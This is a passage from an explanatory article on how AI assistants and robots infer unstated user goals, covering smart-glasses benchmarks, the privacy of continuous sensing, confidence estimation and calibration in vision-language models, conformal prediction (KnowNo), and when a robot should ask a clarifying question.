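| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 87.6 | 49.8 |
| InternVL2.5, 78 billion | 86.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| InternVL2.5, 8 billion | 67.4 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 43.1 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 71.5 | 24.7 |
| InternVL2.5, 2 billion | 44.2 | 21.3 |

Veerabadran and colleagues report that the top-scoring model produces relevant goals 55% of the time. But that figure is an average score in which borderline answers earn half a point, so it could also come from 40% very relevant, 30% borderline and 30% irrelevant answers.

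The gap between the columns arises partly because a list leaves out most of the competing goals. Suppose a model watching the person with the styrofoam gives a probability of 0.30 to buying bin bags, 0.20 to the recycling search and 0.02 to each of the three wrong options on the list. The remaining 0.44 is spread over many other goals. If the model has to write the goal, it suggests buying bin bags. The list doesn't include bin bags, so the same probabilities lead the model to choose the recycling search, which has 0.20 of the 0.26 assigned to the listed options, or 77%.

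The two scores can also rank models differently. The smallest Qwen model was far better than Llama at choosing a goal but worse at writing one, even though Llama saw only one frame of each video and the others saw 32. A model that scores well on multiple choice therefore won't necessarily make useful suggestions.

The written scores depend on the judge, so the researchers compared it with people. Human raters watched each video and scored seven goals from different models, without seeing the reference goal. The researchers then checked whether the judge ranked pairs of goals for the same video in the same order as the raters. When it had the reference goal and the script's clues, the judge matched the human ranking 76.8% of the time, about as often as another human rater did (75.2%). A measure of each answer's similarity to the reference goal matched the human ranking only 59.5% of the time.

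This supports using the judge to compare models, but it supports the 55% figure less strongly, because a judge that scored every answer slightly too high would still rank them correctly. The comparison also used only recordings where sight and sound were enough. Nobody asked people to write goals, so it is unclear how far 55% falls short of what a person could do.

All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher. Larger models did better within each family, which Veerabadran and colleagues take as a sign that future models might become good enough to use. But progress on other tests doesn't guarantee this. GPT-5.4, for example, was still weak on the goal questions in MMToM-QA.

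### Which extra evidence helps?

Veerabadran and colleagues also measured how much each kind of evidence adds to video. They ran the models with and without sound, app data or past behaviour, testing each on recordings where it was relevant. Adding the relevant evidence raised scores by up to 35% on multiple choice and up to 30% on written goals. Sound helped more than app data or past behaviour.

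One likely reason is that people sometimes say what they want aloud, without addressing anyone. In one recording, the wearer goes through a to-do list, reaches "file taxes" and says they are not sure how to do it. From the video alone, a model suggested a relaxing music playlist, but with the transcript it suggested searching for how to file taxes. In another recording, an injured wearer says they should look for a chiropractor online. In both cases, the wearer states the goal without asking the assistant for anything.

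App data and past behaviour helped less because most of the material was irrelevant. Each recording comes with about 8,900 characters of app data, and only one calendar entry might matter. When the researchers kept only the relevant entries, scores rose by up to a further 12%. Doing the same for past behaviour added at most 5.6%.

Under Bayes' rule, an irrelevant detail such as a dentist's appointment next month wouldn't change the belief about the user's goal. A VLM doesn't calculate likelihoods explicitly, so it has to learn which details to ignore. The largest models did this fairly well when given all four kinds of evidence, but the small and medium models did worse with all four than with only the relevant kinds. This is a problem for glasses, because a model that runs on them has to be small.

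Models sometimes guessed the wrong goal even when they had the right clue. In one recording, the relevant calendar entry was a deadline for a university application, but there was a Christmas tree in the background. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model suggested searching for tree decorations, even when it received only the relevant entry. The invented calendar also placed the scene in June, so the app data and the video didn't match the way a real person's would.

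*IntPro* (2026) offers a way to cut down the irrelevant history. It keeps a library for each user, in which every entry pairs a past situation with what the user wanted and a short explanation of how the situation showed it. When the present situation leaves the user's intent open, the system can use the library as follows:

1. It writes several possible explanations of what the user might want now.
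2. It searches the library for past explanations that resemble them.
3. It uses the matching entries to help choose between the possibilities.

The library works like a personal prior, but a model may not use the right memory even when it is found. In one WAGIBench recording, a participant who liked to play music while tidying was standing in a cluttered space. The Qwen model received only the relevant memory and still suggested tips for organising a home.

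A personal library could also reinforce mistakes. If the wearer accepts a suggestion of music out of politeness and the system stores this as a preference, the next suggestion of music will look better supported than it is. The same kind of false confirmation occurred in the Lumière experiment.

### Knowing when to speak

WAGIBench assumes that the wearer starts the interaction, so the model never has to decide whether to help. Every recording leads up to a goal, unlike most of an ordinary day. Veerabadran and colleagues say that testing this decision would require a new dataset with many more moments when no help is needed.

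Moments when the wearer doesn't want help matter because there are so many of them. Suppose an assistant considers speaking once a minute for 16 hours, and the wearer would welcome help at 10 of those 960 moments. If the assistant spoke at 90% of those 10 moments and 5% of the other 950, it would make 9 well-timed offers and about 48 unwanted ones. If it also guessed the right goal 55% of the time, only about 5 of its 57 offers would be useful. Even if it spoke at only 1% of the moments when help wasn't wanted, it would still make about as many unwanted offers as well-timed ones.

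Several tests from 2026 assess when a model responds. *IPIBench* (2026) has 3,738 questions about 1,831 videos, some first-person and some not, and the model receives each video as a continuous stream. Existing models often responded too early or too late, even when they had only one thing to watch for. They also struggled to combine answering questions with offering help over several turns.

*EgoVoice* (2026) treats silence as one of the assistant's options. Its test uses first-person recordings from the existing HoloAssist collection, with added labels for when an assistant should speak and what it should say. *Pro²Assist* (2026) covers help with multi-step tasks. A known procedure makes the person's goal easier to guess, because the assistant can work out which step they have reached and has fewer goals to consider.

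According to *Intent Lenses* (2026), Satori models what the wearer believes, wants and intends, while Sensible Agent uses the wearer's situation to decide both what help to give and how to deliver it. Delivery matters because a wearer in the middle of a conversation might be annoyed by a spoken suggestion that they would have welcomed as text.

An assistant may also have to prepare for goals the wearer doesn't have yet. To tell someone where they left their keys, for example, it needs to have recorded the place when they put them down. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) tests this with tasks that involve capturing information, tracking changes and locating objects over time. It identifies failures including starting late, raising false alarms and not keeping a memory up to date. *Vinci2* (2026) argues that help over continuous video requires memory and reasoning across long periods of activity.

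*Omni Demand Understanding* (2026) gives a model a series of video clips from one scene, along with the assistant's earlier replies in the conversation, and asks what the user wants in the last clip. To measure how much the sound and pictures add, one version of the input replaces them with a transcript.

### What Meta and Google have released

Smart glasses on the market mostly respond only when the wearer prompts them. Google began taking orders for its Intelligent Eyewear on 12 November 2026, and TweakPC's *Google zeigte erste Gemini-Brillen ab 395 US-Dollar mit Fokus auf Datenschutz* (2026) gives their sale date as 10 December. Brown (2026), who tried them for half an hour, reports in *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses* that they have a camera but no display.

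The wearer of Gemini-powered smartglasses starts Google's assistant by saying "Hey Gemini" or tapping the frame. Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered Smartglasses Debut* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that the assistant can draw on the wearer's Google data and preferences. Google suggests asking for a recommendation while looking at a bookshelf, or looking at an event poster and having the assistant add the event to a calendar. These uses combine video with personal data, but the wearer still makes a request.

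Only leaked code suggests that the assistant might go further and turn on the camera by itself to answer questions about the wearer's surroundings. Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026) found the text inside the Google app and described it in October in *Google's next Gemini trick could change how you use Android XR glasses*. It also suggested that users would probably be able to disable the feature. The same code pointed to the "Hey Gemini" phrase, which Google did release, but that doesn't confirm the camera feature.

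Meta has come closer to offering unrequested help, though first on phones. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announces an agent that remembers what matters to a person and makes suggestions unprompted. For example, it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. It checks with the person before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, so a wrong guess about their goal should do less harm. Meta says the agent is "coming soon to AI glasses", a plan that Shanklin (2026) also reported in September in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*.

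Meta's glasses already have a newer AI model, which UploadVR's *Meta's Muse Spark AI Model Replacing Llama 4 On Its Smart Glasses* describes as a significant upgrade on most of them. Battery life is another constraint. In September 2025, Meta said it wanted its assistant to be always available, without a wake word, but the feature that continuously used the camera could then run for only an hour or two.

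Meta is testing prototype "super-sensing" glasses that could take a photo every few seconds and sample sound throughout the day, according to a Financial Times report cited in The News International's *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (2026). At one photo every five seconds, a 16-hour day would produce 11,520 photos. Meta has not announced the glasses as a product.

### What continuous sensing means for privacy

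An assistant that guesses unstated goals has to observe the wearer before it is clear whether the observation will be useful. It also works better with access to calendars, messages and records of past behaviour, which are some of the wearer's most private data.

Muse shows the kinds of protection a company can offer. According to Meta, each person's agent and data are on a separate virtual computer, and people choose which apps the agent can use. They can tell it to forget things, inspect a record of what it has done and opt out of letting Meta train its models on their interactions. Meta also says it doesn't share the conversations or stored data with its advertising systems. It plans a later version with encryption "so not even Meta can access it", which implies the current version doesn't offer that guarantee.

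*Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) lists face redaction, indicator lights and encrypted data among the protections for Google's glasses. Slashdot reports that Google has also promised not to use captured photos or videos to train AI or target advertising.

Bystanders have fewer choices, since they didn't buy the glasses or accept any settings. Their main protection has been a small light that shows when the camera is recording. According to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), the light comes on when the camera takes photos or videos to keep, but not when it is used to help the assistant understand a scene. The 2023 Ray-Ban Meta glasses are an exception, since their light is designed to come on whenever the camera is in use.

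Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every interaction with the assistant, and would then miss it when someone was taking a photo. It also argues that bystanders care more about images the wearer might share than about a camera translating a menu. For uses without a light, Meta says it takes steps such as removing key identifying information.

The first argument is plausible, and it applies even more strongly to glasses that observe all day. But following it leaves bystanders unable to tell whether the camera is off or the assistant is using it, or to check whether the software has removed their identifying information. The light becomes less informative to people nearby as an assistant relies more on continuous observation to infer goals.

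Some owners have also disabled the light. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta is removing marketplace listings that offer to disable it, and may ban or sue the people behind them. Meta's newer protections disable the camera if someone covers or damages the light. Biometric Update argues that these protections make secret photography harder but don't address glasses that continuously observe and interpret their surroundings. In May 2026, the attorney general of Texas opened an investigation into whether Meta's glasses unlawfully record people or collect biometric information without adequate notice or consent.

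Meta has said that it won't store the raw footage from super-sensing. The News International points out that information extracted from the footage could still go into AI training. Deleting a photo of a conversation doesn't remove the privacy risk if the system keeps a note of who was there and what they discussed. People who are nowhere near the glasses can be affected too, because an assistant that reads the wearer's messages also reads what the wearer's friends wrote.

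Meta has also added glasses without cameras in response to privacy concerns, according to Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026*. These remove the risk of covert filming, but an assistant on them would have to guess from sound, app data and past behaviour. In WAGIBench, video was relevant in more cases than any other kind of evidence.

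## How can an agent tell how unsure it is?

Before an agent acts on a belief, it has to know how far to trust that belief. Entropy helps only if the probabilities are reliable, which is doubtful when they come from a VLM. Lu and colleagues, for instance, treated VLM scores only as relative weights. The agent also needs to know why it is unsure, because looking again resolves only some doubts.

### Reasons for doubt

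A robot asked to fetch a cup might give each of three cups a probability of one third for different reasons. If the person asked for "the blue cup", the room may be too dark for the robot to see colours, and a better view would resolve the uncertainty. Or all three cups may be blue, and only the person knows which one they want. If the person asked for "the Delft cup", the robot may see all three clearly but never have learned what Delftware looks like, so it needs training or someone else's judgement. The entropy is 1.58 bits in every case, so the robot can't use it to choose the right remedy.

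Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, built a robot arm that tries to distinguish missing evidence from an unstated preference. A camera on the arm sends pictures to a VLM, which decides after each one whether to move the camera, ask the user or select an object. They compared it with three methods that kept the camera still until they had chosen an object. They ran each method once in each of nine scenes, and the table shows how many scenes each method resolved correctly.

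| What was missing | Scenes | Moves the camera | Picks at once | Asks about one object at a time | Asks the user to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail of an object in view | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| The user's preference | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The object itself, which was out of view | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first five scenes, asking worked because the user supplied details the robot could have found itself. The robot that moved its camera needed no questions in those scenes, although it took 16 new views to find the volume marker on a book. When the requested medicine was out of view, the fixed-camera methods could only choose among the wrong boxes.

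Looking also improved the robot's questions about preferences. After reading the packages, the robot could ask which of three named medicines the user needed, whereas a fixed-camera method asked about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". The study ran only one trial per combination, so it shows that the distinction can work but not how often it does.

### Recognising an ambiguous request

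In *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) call an instruction ambiguous if a robot would have to either make a dangerous guess or ask a question before carrying it out. They collected 22,081 instructions for 703 indoor scenes and tested whether models could tell which were ambiguous. The table shows the percentage that each of three systems classified correctly without training on the task.

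| Kind of instruction | Example | Number | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | LLaVA-Video | AmbiVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects of that kind | "the cup" | 5,333 | 3.1 | 90.4 | 53.6 |
| Vague description | "the large chair" | 2,216 | 5.9 | 97.2 | 87.6 |
| Depends on the viewpoint | "to the left of" | 1,750 | 0.3 | 88.1 | 78.1 |
| Unclear action | "deal with the cup" | 2,302 | 0.9 | 92.0 | 58.6 |
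| Clear | "the chair by the window" | 10,480 | 98.4 | 20.5 | 67.7 |
| All instructions | | 22,081 | 48.1 | 57.9 | 66.2 |

LLaVA-NeXT-Video labelled almost all requests clear, so a robot using it would hardly ever ask for clarification. LLaVA-Video labelled most requests ambiguous, and a robot using it would question most of the clear ones.

Ding and colleagues' AmbiVer finds candidate objects in several views, merges detections of the same object, and gives a VLM the best picture of each object along with a map of the room. Without the merging step, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 58.6%. Poor perception can make a clear request seem ambiguous, as when a robot counts one cup twice and treats "the cup" as if it could mean either of two objects.

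Training on about 20,000 of the instructions raised the other models to between 77% and 83% on held-out scenes, where AmbiVer reached 85%. On seven scenes from another dataset, without training, AmbiVer scored 72% and the best other model scored 64%. Real requests may be harder, because the researchers kept only instructions on which three annotators agreed. The test also leaves out gestures, which can clarify a request that is ambiguous in writing. An agent should therefore judge ambiguity after combining all its evidence.

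### Getting a confidence number from a large model

#### Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. If the model has to answer with a single letter, developers can use these probabilities directly to measure its confidence. Suppose the letters for the teacup, mug and tumbler get 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, and other tokens share the remaining 0.10. Dividing each letter's probability by their total, 0.90, gives confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extracted confidence from multiple-choice answers this way.

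Uncertainty is harder to score in longer answers. "The white teacup on the left" and "the left-hand teacup" mean the same thing, but a model splits probability between them. Token probabilities therefore mix doubt about wording with doubt about meaning, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out.

The model's temperature also matters because it controls how strongly the model favours its most probable tokens. Developers often keep it low to get steady answers. At a temperature of 0.1, the model raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results so they sum to 1. The teacup's 0.6 becomes 0.999, which hides most of the agent's uncertainty.

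#### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, which works even when a company doesn't provide token probabilities. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues tried this with twelve open models in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). The models gave the maximum confidence in 80.7% of the replies with a readable number, whether or not the answer was right.

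Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether a model's stated confidence responds to its reasoning. They measured confidence just before and just after the model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck". In Qwen3-VL-4B, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. As they hid more of the reasoning, confidence fell slightly, then rose again when they hid all of it. A robot's written doubts may therefore have little effect on the confidence it reports.

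A better way to question the model is to show it its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability it assigns to the token "true", known as P(true).

#### Agreement among repeated answers

The third approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and see whether the answers agree. If seven of ten answers refer to the teacup in various words and three refer to the mug, grouping them by meaning gives proportions of 0.7 and 0.3. The entropy of these proportions, called semantic entropy, is 0.88 bits.

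Agreement among a model's replies can mislead because the model may repeat the same mistake. In an example from *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), every reply about an ambiguous picture was "pouch", so the entropy was low. To catch such cases, the paper's method alters the picture slightly and checks whether the answer changes.

#### How well do these numbers work?

Seifi and colleagues measured how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The computation each method needs is counted in model runs.

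| Method | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Ten samples, graded similarity | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

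The token methods in the table use only the most uncertain token in the answer. This works for a short reply such as "the mug", but one token is weak evidence of whether a whole paragraph is right. Methods that compare repeated samples have little disagreement to measure on multiple-choice questions, where ten replies fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average.

P(true) improved with model size, from an average of 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.75 for those with 26 billion or more. The sampling methods showed no such trend, so P(true) may be the better choice for large models.

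Even the best method falls well short of what an agent needs. Suppose an agent must withhold enough answers that at most 20% of those it gives are wrong. With the best method, the models could answer 51% of the short questions. A method that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have let them answer 78%, because the 62% they got right would then make up four-fifths of the answers given. These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

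Results also vary between models and tasks, so a developer has to test the methods on the model and task they will actually use. On one test, Dang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence scored 0.36, which means it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Its token probabilities scored 0.86. For InternVL2.5-4B on a test of professional knowledge, the order was reversed, with 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.32 for token probabilities.

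#### Which doubts do they detect?

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used photographs and questions from blind people to test whether confidence methods detect different problems. Some items had a poor image, some had an unclear question, and in others the image and question didn't fit together. Most of this last group were ambiguous references, such as when a user says "the cup" to a robot and there are three cups.

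These mismatches were the hardest problem to detect for eight of the nine VLMs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, semantic entropy separated unclear questions from clean items with an AUROC of 0.83, but separated mismatches from clean items with an AUROC of only 0.75. Each test compared one problem with clean items, so the results don't show whether a method can tell one problem from another.

Some methods may also succeed for the wrong reason. On Gemma 4 12B, answer length identified poor images better than semantic entropy did (0.87 against 0.77). Length was a strong clue because the model refused to answer 71% of the questions about poor images but only 3% of those about clean images. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best sampling method scored 0.67.

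Statisticians often divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data itself. Wang and colleagues cite arguments that this division is too coarse for agents that can act. A single photograph can't show whether a cup is chipped on the far side, but a robot that can walk around the table can check.

### What calibration measures

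An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the guesses it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers commonly measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group guesses with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

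The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the agent gave to what happened. If the agent was 80% confident and wrong, p is 0.2. Lower is better for all three measures.

Suppose a robot makes five guesses about which cup someone wants, and only the last is wrong. The table compares three sets of confidence numbers for these guesses.

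| Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.99 | 80% | 0.19 | 0.196 | 0.929 |
| Always 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 when right, 0.40 when wrong | 80% | 0.16 | 0.040 | 0.186 |

In the second row, each right guess adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the Brier total and the wrong one adds (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. These add up to 0.80, which divided by five gives 0.160. For the negative log-likelihood, each right guess adds −ln(0.8) = 0.223 and the wrong one adds −ln(0.2) = 1.609. The first row scores badly on this measure because one wrong guess at 99% confidence adds 4.605.

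The robot can be accurate but badly calibrated, because accuracy depends only on which cup it ranks first. Lowering the temperature raised the top cup's probability from 0.6 to 0.999 without changing the choice. Counting the same evidence twice also makes the robot too confident, and this can happen when speech and pointing share an error.

The table also shows why a low calibration error isn't enough. The robot that always gives 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every guess the same number, so we can't tell which one to check. The numbers in the last row show this despite their higher calibration error. Seifi and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. After they adjusted each method's scores using labelled examples, all the methods had calibration errors of 0.11 to 0.13, no better than giving every answer the same average chance of error, but the Brier score still distinguished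 the better methods.

Adjustments like this can correct inflated confidence scores but add little information about which answers are wrong. Dang and colleagues combined token probabilities, stated confidence and the agreement between them. For GPT-4o on one test, the combination had a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.060 for the better of the two original methods. The AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

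Training has a similar limit. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports cutting the calibration error of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098. But when Yang and colleagues replaced the image description from a model trained this way with a different one, the model's confidence barely changed in 82% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the original model. They point out that a model could achieve a low calibration error by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty, without checking each answer.

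### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can work with badly calibrated scores. Instead of correcting them, it uses past cases to decide how many options the agent should keep. A designer would apply it to the cups as follows:

1. Collect requests for which the right cup is known, and set them aside for this purpose.
2. Run the model on each request and record the score it gives to the right cup.
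3. Choose how often the retained options should include the right one, such as 80% of the time.
4. Subtract each recorded score from 1, so that a high number means the model did badly. With N cases and a target of 1 − ε, sort these numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
5. For a new request, keep every cup that scores at least 1 − q.

Suppose the right cup scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 in nine past requests. For a target of 80%, the position is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. When each score is subtracted from 1, the eighth-lowest result is 0.70, so the threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

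In the earlier example with speech and pointing, the mug scored 0.521, the teacup 0.344 and the tumbler 0.135. The robot kept the mug and the teacup. If the mug had scored 0.88 and the others less than 0.10, it would have kept only the mug.

The method works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the right cup's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. The robot rules out the right cup only if its score is one of the two lowest, which happens 20% of the time.

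With a stricter target, the robot keeps more options. At 90%, the threshold falls to 0.10 and all three cups stay. At 95%, the calculation needs the tenth-ranked number, but there are only nine, so the robot has to keep everything. It would need at least 19 past cases before it could rule out any options at that target.

#### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced this use of conformal prediction for robots that plan with language models. In its system, KnowNo, a language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and uses the model's token probabilities for the five option letters as scores. If exactly one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks for help. If told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal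 one, the robot should keep both options and ask which bowl to use.

For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues treated each whole task as one case and recorded the lowest score among its correct steps. They calibrated the system on 400 cases. Because these cases could be unrepresentative by chance, they also tightened the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

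In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, it chose correctly 62% of the time. The guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the robot then asks more questions. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two option letters, the planner still reached 87% but needed help 86% of the time. A robot could meet any target by keeping every option and always asking, so the success rate means little unless we also know how often the robot asks.

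#### Scoring predicted outcomes

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption, so its system can detect a lack of skill as well as an ambiguous request. The system samples ten possible movements, and a learned model of the world predicts the outcome of each. A VLM describes these outcomes in words, such as "the cup ends up in the left bin". The system then scores the different outcomes against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above".

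If the system keeps a single outcome, the robot acts. If it keeps more than one option, the robot asks. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to correct its movement and trains on the correction.

The VLM was overconfident when asked directly for scores, especially when every sampled movement led to the same outcome. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list what the user might mean and how probable each meaning is. The VLM scores the outcomes under each meaning, and the system averages the scores, weighted by the probability of each meaning. Suppose the user asks for a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten movements use the right-hand hole. If there is a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" gets a score of about 0.10 instead of almost zero.

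The system was calibrated on 80 cases with a target of 85%. In 20 trials with ambiguous instructions about which bin to put a cup in, a similar system without calibration succeeded 10 times. The calibrated system succeeded 13 times, and this rose to 16 after training on human corrections.

#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is only that the retained options will include the right one at the chosen rate. In the office kitchen, KnowNo chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

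The success rate also depends on correct inputs and on people answering the robot's questions correctly. KnowNo needs an accurate description of the objects in the scene. The system from Yuan and colleagues needs predictions that match what would happen and descriptions that are correct and complete.

The rate is an average over requests, so it can be high even when the results for one person are poor. Suppose one member of a household makes two-thirds of the requests, and the robot keeps the right option for 95% of them but for only 50% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 80%.

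The guarantee no longer holds for new users or rooms if their requests differ from those used for calibration. In a home where people call bowls "cups", the right option might score below 0.30 in 40% of requests. The robot would then keep that option only 60% of the time, and the calculation would not reveal the change. The robot's own learning can also invalidate the guarantee, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of training.

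Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect new cases in the user's home, with the user telling it what they meant each time. Labelling their own 400 cases took 1.5 to 4 hours, which is a lot to ask of every new household.

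## When should an agent ask, look again or act?

A robot that uses KnowNo asks for help whenever conformal prediction leaves it with more than one option. This limits how often the robot picks the wrong option, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be or how much a question would bother the person. An agent can account for both by comparing what it expects to gain from acting now with what it expects to gain from asking first.

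### The value of a question

Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, R the reward for being right and L the loss from being wrong. Acting immediately is worth:

value of acting = p × R − (1 − p) × L

If the agent asks first, it pays the cost of the question, c. It then updates its belief with the answer and acts on its new best guess. Since it doesn't know the answer in advance, it averages over the possible answers:

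value of asking = −c + Σ P(answer) × (value of acting after that answer)

The agent should ask a question when it expects the answer to improve the outcome, compared with acting now, by enough to outweigh the time and effort of asking. This expected improvement is called the value of information.

In the earlier example, speech and pointing together gave the mug a probability of 0.52, the teacup 0.34 and the tumbler 0.14. Suppose the right cup is worth 1 and a wrong cup is worth 0. Fetching the mug then has an expected value of 0.52. The mug is in the middle, so the robot could ask, "Is it the middle one?"

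- The answer is yes with a probability of 0.52. The robot is then certain, and fetching the mug is worth 1.
- The answer is no with a probability of 0.48. The teacup's probability rises to 0.34 / 0.48 = 0.71, so fetching it is worth 0.71.

The average is 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.71, or about 0.86. Asking improves the robot's prospects by 0.34, so the question is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than that.

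A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. In the CLIPS example, one door led to both gems, so the robot could open it without asking which gem the person wanted.

#### How the stakes change the decision

If a question would reveal what the user wants, asking it turns every possible mistake into a success. The question is therefore worth (1 − p) × (R + L), where p is the probability that the agent's best guess is right, R is the reward for success and L is the loss from an error. A robot that is 90% certain, with a reward of 1 and no loss from an error, should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 0.1. If an error loses 5, acting immediately is worth only 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and the robot should ask if the penalty is less than 0.6.

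The table shows how certain the robot must be before acting beats asking, if the question costs 0.1.

| Loss from an error | Act without asking if certainty is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 98.3% |
| 20 | 99.5% |

A robot that is 96% sure which cup a person wants should hand it over without asking if the cups are empty. It should ask first if a wrong cup could contain milk and the person is allergic to it.

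When errors carry a large penalty, doing nothing may also be better than acting. Suppose fetching the wrong cup loses 5 points, and the person has just said they don't want the middle one. Fetching the teacup now has an expected value of 0.71 − 0.29 × 5 = −0.74, so the robot should ask another question or leave the cups alone.

### MIGU's one-question rule

Lu and colleagues use this approach in MIGU, with a reward for success but no separate loss for an error. After combining the words and the gesture, the system does the following:

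1. It keeps the most probable candidates until they cover at least 90% of the belief, drops the others and rescales the probabilities.
2. A VLM checks which candidates have each attribute on a fixed list, covering features such as colour, size, shape and relative position.
3. Any attribute that divides the candidates into two groups becomes a possible yes-or-no question, unless the user has already mentioned it.
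4. The system finds the most valuable question and asks it if that is worth more than acting. It acts as soon as it has an answer.

For the three cups, the mug and the teacup cover only 86% of the belief, so the tumbler stays on the list.

In one robot trial, the request could have meant any of several bottles, and the two leading candidates had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. These add up to 0.95, so the steps above would drop the other candidates and rescale these two to 0.57 and 0.43. A question that separates the two would then be worth 0.43, before subtracting the penalty for asking. The robot asked, and the answer identified the bottle.

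Lu and colleagues tested four versions of the system on a wheeled humanoid robot, repeating each of eight tasks three times. The table shows how often the robot planned the task successfully.

| Version | Success rate | Successful runs out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Words and scene only | 45.8% | 11 |
| Pointing only | 41.7% | 10 |
| Both, without a question | 83.3% | 20 |
| Both, with a question if worthwhile | 91.7% | 22 |

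The improvement from asking was only two runs, which could easily be chance. The improvement from combining words and pointing was much larger.

The calculation also assumes that people always answer correctly. If the robot got the wrong answer 10% of the time, because the person made a mistake or the robot misheard them, asking about the middle cup would improve its prospects by about 0.25 instead of 0.34.

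Allowing only one question keeps the interaction fast, but it can make a robot ask too rarely. Suppose the user wants one of four equally likely cups, a large and a small one in white and the same in blue. The robot scores 1 for choosing the right cup and loses 0.3 for each question. Guessing immediately has an expected score of 0.25. One question narrows the choice to two cups, so asking and then guessing has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the robot doesn't ask. Asking about both colour and size would score 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, but the robot has to plan more than one step ahead to find this option.

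### An earlier robot that planned its questions

*Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) used a POMDP to decide when a robot should ask. The robot could hand over an item, point at one and ask "this one?", or wait for more speech or pointing. It gained 10 points for handing over the right item and lost 12.5 for a wrong one, 6 for asking a question and 1 for waiting.

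With these numbers, a question that removed all the robot's uncertainty would be worth asking whenever the robot was less than 73% sure (1 − 6 / 22.5). The robot's planner was more flexible than this rule because it looked two actions ahead, sampling ten possible responses from the person after each action, and so could compare asking with waiting. It also included a 1% chance that a "yes" or "no" was misleading.

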